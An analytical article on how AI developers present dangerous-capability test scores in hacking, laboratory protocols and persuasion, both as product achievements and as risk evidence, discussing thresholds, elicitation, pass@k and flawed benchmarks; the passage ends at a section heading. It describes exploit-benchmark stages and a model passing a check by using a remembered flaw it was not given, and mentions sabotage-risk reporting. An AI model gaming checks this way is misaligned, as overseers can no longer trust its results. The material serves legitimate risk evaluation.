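# Dangerous-capability scores presented as achievements and as warnings

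## What a dangerous-capability score is and where it is published

A dangerous-capability score is a test result on an ability that could help someone cause serious harm, so a higher score can mean a higher risk. Before they release a model, AI developers test whether it can break into computer systems, find the mistake in a laboratory procedure or change people's minds. Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both protective and harmful purposes, so developers publish the scores both when they sell a model and when they judge how dangerous it is.

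Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is an example of both settings. In the launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic called it "the best coding model in the world" and cited its score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials. The benchmark is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which succeeds if it passes tests the model cannot see.

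Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the same model instead uses the benchmark as a checkpoint for risk, counting only the 45 problems that human annotators had rated at more than an hour's work. An average above 50% would suggest that the model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own. Anthropic watches for this because a model that does much of the work of AI research could advance the field faster than anyone could assess the risks. Sonnet 4.5 fixed an average of 20.4 of the 45 problems (45.3%), about two short of the threshold.

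The percentages are compatible because the hard problems make up 9% of the set. If the two runs had much the same set-up, the model solved about 80% of the other 455 problems. The checkpoint also mattered little, since Anthropic wrote that its models were "arguably" at that level anyway and that it had already met the security standard for it.

Measuring risk is the older of the two uses. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI made the benchmark to track, under its own safety framework, how well models act without supervision. An earlier version had made models look weaker than they were, because some of its tests rejected good fixes and some of its bug reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems and kept 500. By February 2026, scores on the benchmark had become a standard figure in model launches.

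OpenAI stopped using the benchmark that same month. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that reject correct fixes. Those 82 problems are about a sixth of the full set, but the 59.4% rate does not carry over to the rest because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the official fix or details of the bug report for some problems, which means those problems were in its training data. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a lower share of faulty problems, 5–10%, in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark, and acknowledges that some problems may still be ambiguous.

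Bad tests push a score down and leaked answers push it up, so it is unclear without further checking whether the 77.2% is too high or too low. The checkpoint is more sensitive to such errors because, with a margin of two problems, a few bad tests among the 45 could determine whether a model falls above or below the line. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. It warns that flaws of this kind can misrepresent the safety case for a model as well as its abilities.

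### The tests

Coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified are relevant to whether a model could do AI research by itself. Three other kinds of test relate more directly to harm to people outside the laboratory.

Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the player exploits a flaw in a test system to retrieve a hidden string. Scoring is easy because the player either retrieves the string or doesn't. In larger tests, the model works inside a simulated network or looks for flaws in real software, as GPT-5.5 did in OpenAI's tests.

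Tests about laboratory work consist largely of protocol tasks, which ask the model to understand or correct a laboratory procedure. In OpenAI's version of one such set, ProtocolQA, the model reads a flawed protocol and a description of the failed result, then has to say how to fix the protocol. No one handles any material, so the score measures knowledge of laboratory work but not how much that knowledge would help in doing it.

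Persuasion tests need human subjects or a substitute. A typical design asks people for their opinion before and after they read a text or talk with the model, and the score is how much their opinion changes. Persuasion is also the least closely tied of the three to formal thresholds. OpenAI removed it from its safety framework in April 2025 and now handles the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations.

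### The documents

A developer's launch post is written for users, customers and the press, but it can include some of the warning too. Anthropic's post for Sonnet 4.5 has prices, new features and customer testimonials. One customer sees "strong promise for red teaming" (attacking one's own systems to find the weak points) and praises the attack scenarios the model generates. In the same post, Anthropic describes the filters it has put on the model to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

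A system card is the technical document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its safety tests and risk classification. Its likely readers are safety researchers, officials and other developers, and the card for Sonnet 4.5 runs to nearly 150 pages. System cards have also begun to present capability results, as launch posts do. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic put a chapter on capabilities between the conclusions on catastrophic risk and the detailed safety tests, with SWE-bench results near the start of the chapter.

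A risk report is any document whose purpose is to assess danger, including the risk sections of a system card. Some risk reports are separate documents. On 10 February 2026, after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work it does. The card's change log links to that report.

Outside evaluators also write reports. They include government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, and private organisations, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk. They write for governments, other researchers and the developer that gave them access. Much of the public learns of their findings through the developer's summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, summarises SecureBio's findings in OpenAI's words. SecureBio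 had about a week in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions, which differ slightly from the one that OpenAI released.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in a developer's safety framework, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. Both refer to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. For the two areas that matter most here, the definitions come to this:

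| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a threat through connected equipment with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes novel attacks from a general goal |

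If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it and must protect it against theft during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI will also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Anthropic ties its protections to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, which includes the weapons filters described in the launch post. For its 2026 models, the company names two chemical and biological thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns novel weapons. CB-1 calls for protections roughly like those Sonnet 4.5 already had, and CB-2 calls for stronger ones. These thresholds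 correspond fairly well to OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology. The two companies' frameworks differed more on hacking. When Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic had no formal hacking threshold at any level and relied on continuing assessment.

No single test decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers set a line for each test, such as the 50% on the hard coding problems, and use it mainly to rule out dangerous abilities. A developer can argue that a model scoring well below the line lacks the ability in question. If the model scores above it, the developer has to investigate further, and may still conclude that the threshold is some way off. Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a threshold without having shown that the model reached it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Sonnet 4.5 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the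 level that requires them, though it never determined that it had. OpenAI similarly says it is "treating" GPT-5.5 as High, which stops short of saying that the model has reached that level.

### What goes into a number

Any score needs a baseline, a human or earlier-model result that the developer compares it with, and the same result can be good or bad news depending on the baseline. On a set of virology questions, OpenAI compares its models with the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On questions about unpublished protocols, it uses the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 36.4%. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it uses the consensus of a group of experts, which scored 80%. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on the virology questions but fell short of the group consensus on the multiple-choice test, so it can accurately be described as "better than experts" or "below the expert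 baseline", depending on the test.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by the uplift a model gives a novice over the tools available in 2021. A test that the model takes by itself does not measure uplift, because its answers may contain information that a novice could have looked up or could not put to use. Anthropic concedes that its computational biology tasks are a less direct measure than trials with people.

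A score also depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, computing budget or extra training. Its effect can be much larger than the difference between one model and the next. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier SWE-bench set with an early scaffold (the software that feeds a model its task and connects it to tools) and 28.3% with a better one. For Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling the model to use its tools a great deal, ideally more than 100 times. The figure rose to 82.0% when the model made several attempts in parallel and a second model chose among them.

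Strong elicitation makes the product look better in a launch post, but in a risk report it is the cautious choice, because an attacker may also try hard. Anthropic therefore also tested versions of Sonnet 4.5 without safety training and counted the best result from any version. For one biology test, OpenAI gives a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals are not mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Even so, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score may come from a weak model or from weak elicitation, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

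Repeated attempts deserve some arithmetic. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, twelve independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8^12, or about 0.07. The model therefore solves the task at least once in twelve attempts about 93% of the time, so the same ability can be described as succeeding "one in five" times or "nearly always", depending on how many attempts are allowed.

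The formula holds for one task at a time. If the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty, putting the average score into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average is again 20%, but after twelve attempts at each task it will have solved only about half of them.

Pass@k is a better guide to danger than the single-attempt rate if the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a system knows when he is in and can discard the failures, but someone with thirty answers to a hard biology question may not know which is right. In Anthropic's test of Sonnet 4.5 on open-ended biology questions, the model averaged 0.48, while the best of its 30 answers to each question averaged 0.79. Anthropic took the lower figure as more faithful, reasoning that an attacker could not check the answers. That seems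 right for a lone amateur, but less clearly so for a team with an expert who can discard the worst answers.

A test can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that it no longer separates a stronger model from a weaker one, or a safe level of capability from an unsafe one. A launch post can present such scores as a triumph, but a risk team can no longer use the test to measure danger. One of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill asks the model to speed up the training of a small language model. The threshold was a fourfold speed-up, the level of an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 2.5 times, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 5.5. Anthropic declared a few of the tasks in that suite saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. To argue that Sonnet 4.5 could not replace a junior researcher, it relied on a second suite, where the model scored 0.514 against a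 threshold of 0.6, and on the opinions of seven of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could.

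## Hacking scores in launch posts and in risk reports

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI published a launch post and a system card for GPT-5.5. Both report results from hacking tests, but OpenAI chose different tests for each. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), has a table near the top with nine benchmarks, mostly for coding, office work and mathematics. The last row is CyberGym, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.4 and 73.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The full results at the end of the post include a second hacking score, 88.1% on a set of internal capture-the-flag hacking challenges, up from 83.7% for GPT-5.4.

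OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists four tests for deciding whether the model was High or Critical in cybersecurity. CyberGym is not one of them, and the CTFs are a different set from those in the launch post.

| Test | Document | What the model has to do | Attempts and scoring | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Launch post | Trigger a known flaw in open-source software from a description of it | Share of tasks solved | 81.8% |
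| Internal CTFs | Launch post | Retrieve hidden strings in the hardest CTFs from earlier system cards and in further hard ones | Share of tasks solved | 88.1% |
| Professional CTFs | System card | Retrieve hidden strings in public challenges of professional difficulty | 16 runs per challenge, scored as pass@12 | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | System card | Find and exploit a flaw in a web application without seeing its code | 3 runs per task, scored as pass@1 | Slightly above earlier models |
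| Cyber ranges | System card | Carry out a whole operation in an emulated network | 16 runs per scenario, with one success enough to pass | 14 of 15 scenarios (93.33%) |
| VulnLMP | System card | Find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks | Graded by proof of impact | Credible leads, no complete attack |

### What the GPT-5.5 tests measure

*CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025) contains 1,507 tasks from real open-source projects. The model receives a general description of a known vulnerability and has to produce an input that triggers it. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that the main condition for success is a crash. Crashing a program is an early step in an attack, and an attacker who wants to control the program still has most of the work to do. Defenders need this step too, since a flaw is easier to fix once someone can reproduce it. The 81.8%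 score is therefore evidence of a skill that both attackers and defenders can use, but it doesn't show whether the model can do the harder steps that follow.

OpenAI's VulnLMP tests those harder steps. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and let it pursue many lines of research in parallel. A crash would earn full marks in CyberGym, but in VulnLMP it counted only as a lead until the model supplied reproducible proof that the flaw affected security. GPT-5.5 continued its research for days, reproduced crashes and explained their causes, and in the best runs it gained some control over a program's memory or execution. It never completed a working attack by itself. The main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into control of the program. OpenAI took the result as evidence both that GPT-5.5 was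 High and that it was not Critical.

The two CTF results are easy to confuse, but they come from different tests. For the system card, OpenAI's in-house expert sorted public challenges by difficulty, and the model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. Each solution had to combine at least two steps of exploitation. GPT-5.5 saturated the professional set, so OpenAI did not test GPT-5.5 Pro on it, a setting of the same model that uses more computing power. For the launch post, OpenAI used the hardest CTFs from its system cards and added more hard challenges, according to a footnote. It does not give the number of attempts behind the 88.1%, so readers can't convert that figure into the card's pass@12. Even so, the launch post's score is more useful for tracking the danger, because its test still separated GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4.

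The paper *CVE-Bench* presents its benchmark, a set of real flaws in web applications, as a response to the "growing risk" from AI agents that carry out attacks by themselves. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble setting up the rest. It hid the applications' code from the model and gave it no description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test is meant to measure consistency, and OpenAI scored it by the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker whose tool works the first time spends less and creates less of the suspicious traffic that defenders look for. The CTFs, which allow twelve attempts, test whether the model can solve a problem at all.

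A model passes a cyber range scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 runs. By the pass@k formula, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would pass such a scenario about 81% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios (93.33%), GPT-5.4 passed 11 (73.33%), and the older GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%). GPT-5.4 failed one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, so a difference of one scenario may be due to luck. GPT-5.5's score is the share of scenarios it can complete at least occasionally, and its reliability could be much lower.

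Results from Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, show how large that difference can be. In Irregular's long scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. Its average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. The improvement therefore looks modest by number of challenges solved but nearly threefold by average success rate. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gives significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled operators, but it also saw limits to what the model could do in real operations, for instance in avoiding exposure.

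OpenAI did not treat the high pass rate in the ranges as a sign of Critical capability. It attributed the gain over GPT-5.4 to persistence and pointed to the model's limited success at finding and exploiting new flaws. That seems a fair reading of the tests, because the ranges contain the kinds of weaknesses attackers commonly encounter, while the Critical definition concerns novel attacks on hardened targets.

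The launch post also includes this classification, in a section on cyber defence. OpenAI writes that it is treating GPT-5.5 as High, that the model did not reach Critical, and that its hacking ability is a step up from GPT-5.4's. It also tells customers about stricter filters on hacking requests, which "some users may find annoying initially". A reader of the whole post would learn of the risk but not of the tests OpenAI used to judge it.

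### Anthropic's general and advanced-risk tests

Anthropic had already made the division explicit in September 2025, when its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated "general" cyber tests, which include public benchmarks such as CyberGym, from "advanced risk" tests, which are closer to the work of a capable attacker. It then used results from the general tests to promote the model to defenders as a tool for finding flaws in their own code before someone else does.

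Sorting tests this way is useful because a model that can trigger a known flaw in a small program may be no help against a defended network, and a single average over both would hide the part that matters for risk. But "general" describes a test's difficulty, and general skills can still do harm. An attacker needs little more than these skills to break into badly maintained software. The set of tests that count as general also has to change as models improve, because a test that only the best models can pass this year may be routine the next.

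### A contest on CyberGym

When a developer publishes a score in a comparison table, its rivals have a reason to try to beat it. On *CyberGym*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public, scored 83%. GPT-5.5 later scored 81.8%.

On 22 June 2026, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders that refuses fewer hacking requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), reports a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, calling it a new state of the art and the highest the company has measured from a single model. The text compares the score only with GPT-5.5's 81.8%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also mentioned "state of the art performance on CyberGym" in a post that day, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates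 GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

The press added the comparison with Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* both compare GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder also lists 73.1% for "Claude Opus 4", though in April OpenAI had attributed that score to Opus 4.7, a much newer model.

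The winning margin is 1.8 percentage points, or about 27 tasks out of 1,507. If the tasks are a random sample of such problems and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. Comparing the models task by task might be more precise, because both faced the same problems. Even then, differences in tools, computing budget or number of refusals could each account for a couple of points. The result is good evidence that the two models are about equally able to reproduce known flaws, but it does little to show that one is better.

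The contest is also weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, because both scores are for triggering flaws that others have already found. On ExploitGym, where the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, OpenAI reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. That gap of nearly 14 points matters more for risk than the 3.8-point gap between the same two models on CyberGym. Neither press report includes an ExploitGym score for Mythos 5, so the contest lacked the comparison most relevant to danger.

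OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) advertises how often the company's models respond to advanced hacking requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and 1.5% for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 95.0% would be an alarming failure in a test of safeguards, but it made the product attractive to security researchers who had complained to OpenAI about constant refusals. Because the figure measures willingness, a higher score does not necessarily mean better answers. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI classed the new model as High, below Critical.

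### ExploitBench before GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the tests it relied on in April. It retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because it considered them saturated, and dropped VulnLMP in favour of newer benchmarks and expert assessments. One of the new benchmarks was ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in May 2026 because they thought existing tests measured too little of what happens after a crash.

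ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. V8 is a hard target. Google offers $10,000 for the first working attack on each of these flaws, even though they are already public. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, and the fix, which shows where the fault was. It then has up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

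Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 milestones. The model first has to run the faulty code, then produce a visible sign of the flaw, usually a crash. Next it has to gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage. It then has to reach memory outside the sandbox and, finally, achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each milestone using random values that change with each run, so a model cannot earn credit by claiming success or reusing an address it saw earlier.

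For their main results, Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw and counted a stage as reached if any run reached it:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 27 | 24 | 37 |
| Controls memory inside the sandbox | 13 | 12 | 35 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 2 | 0 | 21 |
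| Runs its own code | 0 | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.5's results support the classification OpenAI gave it in April. Even with access to the fix, the model could trigger most of the flaws but could not complete an attack on any of them. A model can therefore score 81.8% on CyberGym without completing any attacks on a hard target. Mythos Preview scored almost the same on CyberGym but completed 18 attacks. Readers could not have seen that difference from the CyberGym table in a launch post.

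The result also depended on how Lee and Brumley ran the model. When GPT-5.5 worked through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed one attack. When the test software prompted it to submit partial work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13. The same prompting cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. No single set-up works best for every model, so using the same one for all of them makes the comparison fair but may understate what a determined user could get from one model.

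### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The second paragraph of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model "saturates" ExploitBench with a score of 100%, alongside near-perfect results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins by stating that Astra is the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

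Unlike in April, the same number appears in both documents. The classification does too, since OpenAI repeats it in the post's section on cybersecurity. The documents differ in the order they present this information and in what appears beside the score. The post's opening includes the perfect score in a list of achievements, and a customer who reads only that part would need to know what ExploitBench is to see that the score is for writing working attacks on a browser component.

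In both documents, OpenAI warns that the 100% may partly reflect memory, because the 41 flaws were public and material about them may have been in Astra's training data. In an example in the card, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from memory and used that one to run its own code. The automatic check for code execution passes whichever flaw the model uses. An attacker could use either route, but the score is meant to measure whether the model can work out an attack from the flaw it was given.

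OpenAI also scored Astra generously, giving it five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ended with the model running its own code, the flaw counted as fully solved. Otherwise, the model received credit for the milestones it had reached across all five. Suppose a model completes an attack once in five attempts and reaches only 4 of the 16 milestones in each of the others. OpenAI's method gives it 100% for that flaw, while an average over the attempts, with the successful one counted as 16 out of 16, gives it 40%. Epoch AI charts this kind of average from the public ExploitBench leaderboard, so the same runs can be reported with two very different percentages. OpenAI's method is suited to estimating what an attacker with time to retry could achieve, but it doesn't measure how reliably Astra succeeds.

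To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8 disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The 61-point gap between Astra's two scores can't be attributed to memory alone, because the versions differ in other ways. The new one gives credit only if the model runs its own code, not for earlier milestones, and it includes official releases of Chrome as targets. Some of the flaws may not permit a complete attack. The 39.0% appears to be an average over repeated runs, since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number.

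In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and says the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when the limit interfered less. Astra's score is therefore seven times Sol's in the table, but closer to three and a half times using the footnote's figure. That is still a large lead, and it is better evidence of a real advance than the perfect score on the old flaws.

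ExploitGym scores raise a similar problem across documents. OpenAI reported 39.5% in June for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained for hacking in the spring, and 42.4% in September for Astra, the first Critical model. These scores are not enough to rank the models or to show that they are close in capability, because OpenAI ran Astra on an updated version of the benchmark that stays offline throughout, and it removed the six-hour time limit. The updated version has 869 tasks, while *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 898.

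OpenAI based its Critical rating on more than benchmarks. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used software, common research tools and up to 64 subagents, helpers that the model can run in parallel. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Within 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In a separate test, it found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

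Irregular's results, which OpenAI summarises in the same card, are less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its published expert tests include successes against one browser and one operating system. Going from two systems to many is a judgement, but it seems sensible because a model that needs so little guidance can be pointed at other targets, and because OpenAI would risk more by rating it too low than too high.

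The public version of Astra cannot achieve the 100% ExploitBench score near the top of its launch post, because OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in production. With those safeguards on, according to OpenAI, Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write even a demonstration attack for a known flaw. The score therefore describes an ability that OpenAI withholds from most of the post's readers. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had sold GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders on the basis that it would answer such requests.

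### Test makers and competition medals

Like AI developers, the people who build benchmarks present hacking ability as both an achievement and a danger. *ExploitGym* calls exploitation "inherently dual-use", since the same skill helps defenders and makes attacks easier. David Brumley, who wrote the ExploitBench paper with Seunghyun Lee, works at both Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. After describing what models can do on ExploitBench, Bugcrowd says its job is "to help frontier model builders improve on that". It builds training environments in which AI agents practise on vulnerable software, so it has a commercial interest in raising scores as well as measuring them. A benchmark built to measure danger can therefore soon become a target for training. This interest is no reason to dismiss the ExploitBench results, because the checks are automatic and the code is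 public, so others can test them.

Groups that study AI risk also describe hacking scores as achievements. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI capabilities, had GPT-5 compete in elite CTF events and published the results as *GPT-5 at CTFs*. Palisade introduced the results by citing the gold medals that AI systems had recently won in mathematics and programming contests, and argued that AI was similarly good at hacking. In one of the year's hardest events, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

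In a warning, a ranking against people has an advantage over a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark because officials and journalists can understand it at once. It would appeal to a sales team for the same reason. But the ranking only measures performance in a CTF, where the organisers build every challenge to have a solution and the players know that there is a hidden string to find. Someone attacking a real company has no such assurance and also has to avoid detection. Palisade's result is strong evidence that GPT-5 could solve hard, well-defined hacking problems, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare in an attack on a defended network.

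## Laboratory-protocol scores in science products and in biological-risk tests

On 20 October 2025, Anthropic announced Claude for Life Sciences, a package that connects its models to laboratory software and scientific databases. To show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good enough for the work, Anthropic cited its score on ProtocolQA, a benchmark of questions about laboratory protocols. The model scored 0.83, against 0.79 for humans and 0.74 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. A month earlier, in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had used the same benchmark as one test of whether the model could help someone acquire a biological weapon.

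### ProtocolQA at Anthropic

ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. For the system card, Anthropic picked the four LAB-Bench tasks it considered most relevant to expert-level skill in biology. They cover laboratory protocols, reading scientific figures, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning (making copies of a piece of DNA). Anthropic set the threshold at human level on all four tasks. Sonnet 4.5 reached or passed human level on only three, so it missed the threshold. The card shows the score for each task only in a chart, but if the run was similar to the one reported in the announcement, ProtocolQA was among the three.

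| | Claude for Life Sciences | Sonnet 4.5 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.83 on ProtocolQA | Human level or better on three of four LAB-Bench tasks |
| Role of the human baseline | A mark that the model has beaten | A threshold for concern, if the model reaches it on all four tasks |
| Older model for comparison | Sonnet 4, which scored 0.74 | Claude Opus 4.1, which scored about the same |
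| Anthropic's conclusion | The model is much better than its predecessors at life-science work | The model needs the same protections as Opus 4.1 |

The choice of older model matters as much as the human baseline. A customer upgrading from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 would see a gain of nine points. Anthropic's risk team compared Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.1, which already had ASL-3 protections, and saw almost no change. Both comparisons are fair, because a customer wants to know how much an upgrade will improve results, while a risk team wants to know whether the new model can do anything that a released model can't.

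The model's lead over humans is only four points. OpenAI used 108 ProtocolQA questions in its own test, and if Anthropic used about as many, that lead amounts to about four questions. The standard error of the model's score would then be about 3.6 points, so the lead could easily be luck, even before allowing for error in the human score. Buntz (2025), in the headline of *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, still wrote that the product "reportedly" outperformed humans at protocol tasks. McKay, in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration*, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it ran the test. The system card gives some of those details for the run it reports, in which the prompt included ten worked examples and the model had no search or bioinformatics tools.

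Anthropic had also explained publicly why such scores worried it, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published six weeks before the product. The post opens with scientists who use Claude through Benchling, a laboratory software company, then cites models that outperform experts, especially in molecular biology, as a reason to guard against weapons development. The October announcement, which offers customers a connection to Benchling, uses a model's ability to outperform humans on protocols to promote the product. The September post also cautions that a quiz score does not measure practical help, and this applies equally to the product.

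### How the question format changes the result

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses ProtocolQA as a risk test but removes the answer options, so the model has to write the fix. The 108 questions concern glaring errors in common published protocols. OpenAI also gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, whose consensus answers scored 54%. The later *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists GPT-5.5's exact score as 37.3%. That is about 40 correct answers, compared with about 58 for the experts, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

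So Sonnet 4.5 was above human level on ProtocolQA and GPT-5.5, a model from seven months later, was well below it. The format could produce such a reversal even if the model and the experts stayed the same. Suppose someone can answer a share s of the questions unaided and, when given options, recognises the right one in a share r of the others. The multiple-choice score is then

score = s + (1 − s) × r

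A model that can answer 37% of the questions unaided and guesses among four options on the rest would score 53%. If it could always rule out two of the wrong options, it would score about 69%. To reach 83%, it would need to recognise the right fix in about 73% of the questions it couldn't answer unaided. Experts who can answer 54% unaided would need to recognise the right fix in only about 54% of the rest to reach 79%. With the same knowledge, the model would therefore be 17 points behind the experts without options and four points ahead with them.

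The reversal requires the model to gain more from the options than the experts do. This is plausible because a model trained on a large amount of text may recognise a correct fix it would not have produced unaided, and the original questions are public and could be in its training data. But the published results do not isolate the effect of the format, because Anthropic and OpenAI tested different models and compared them with different people. OpenAI's baseline is also a consensus, which tends to score higher than a typical member of the group because individual mistakes cancel out.

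A scientist with a failed experiment has no list of possible answers, and OpenAI considers its open-ended version harder and more realistic than multiple choice. Multiple choice is still useful in risk testing, because a model that can't recognise the right fix is unlikely to supply it unprompted. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the ability, but a high score is weak evidence that it would be useful in the lab, so the format suits Anthropic's screening in the system card better than the company's claim in the product announcement.

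### TroubleshootingBench and the choice of experts

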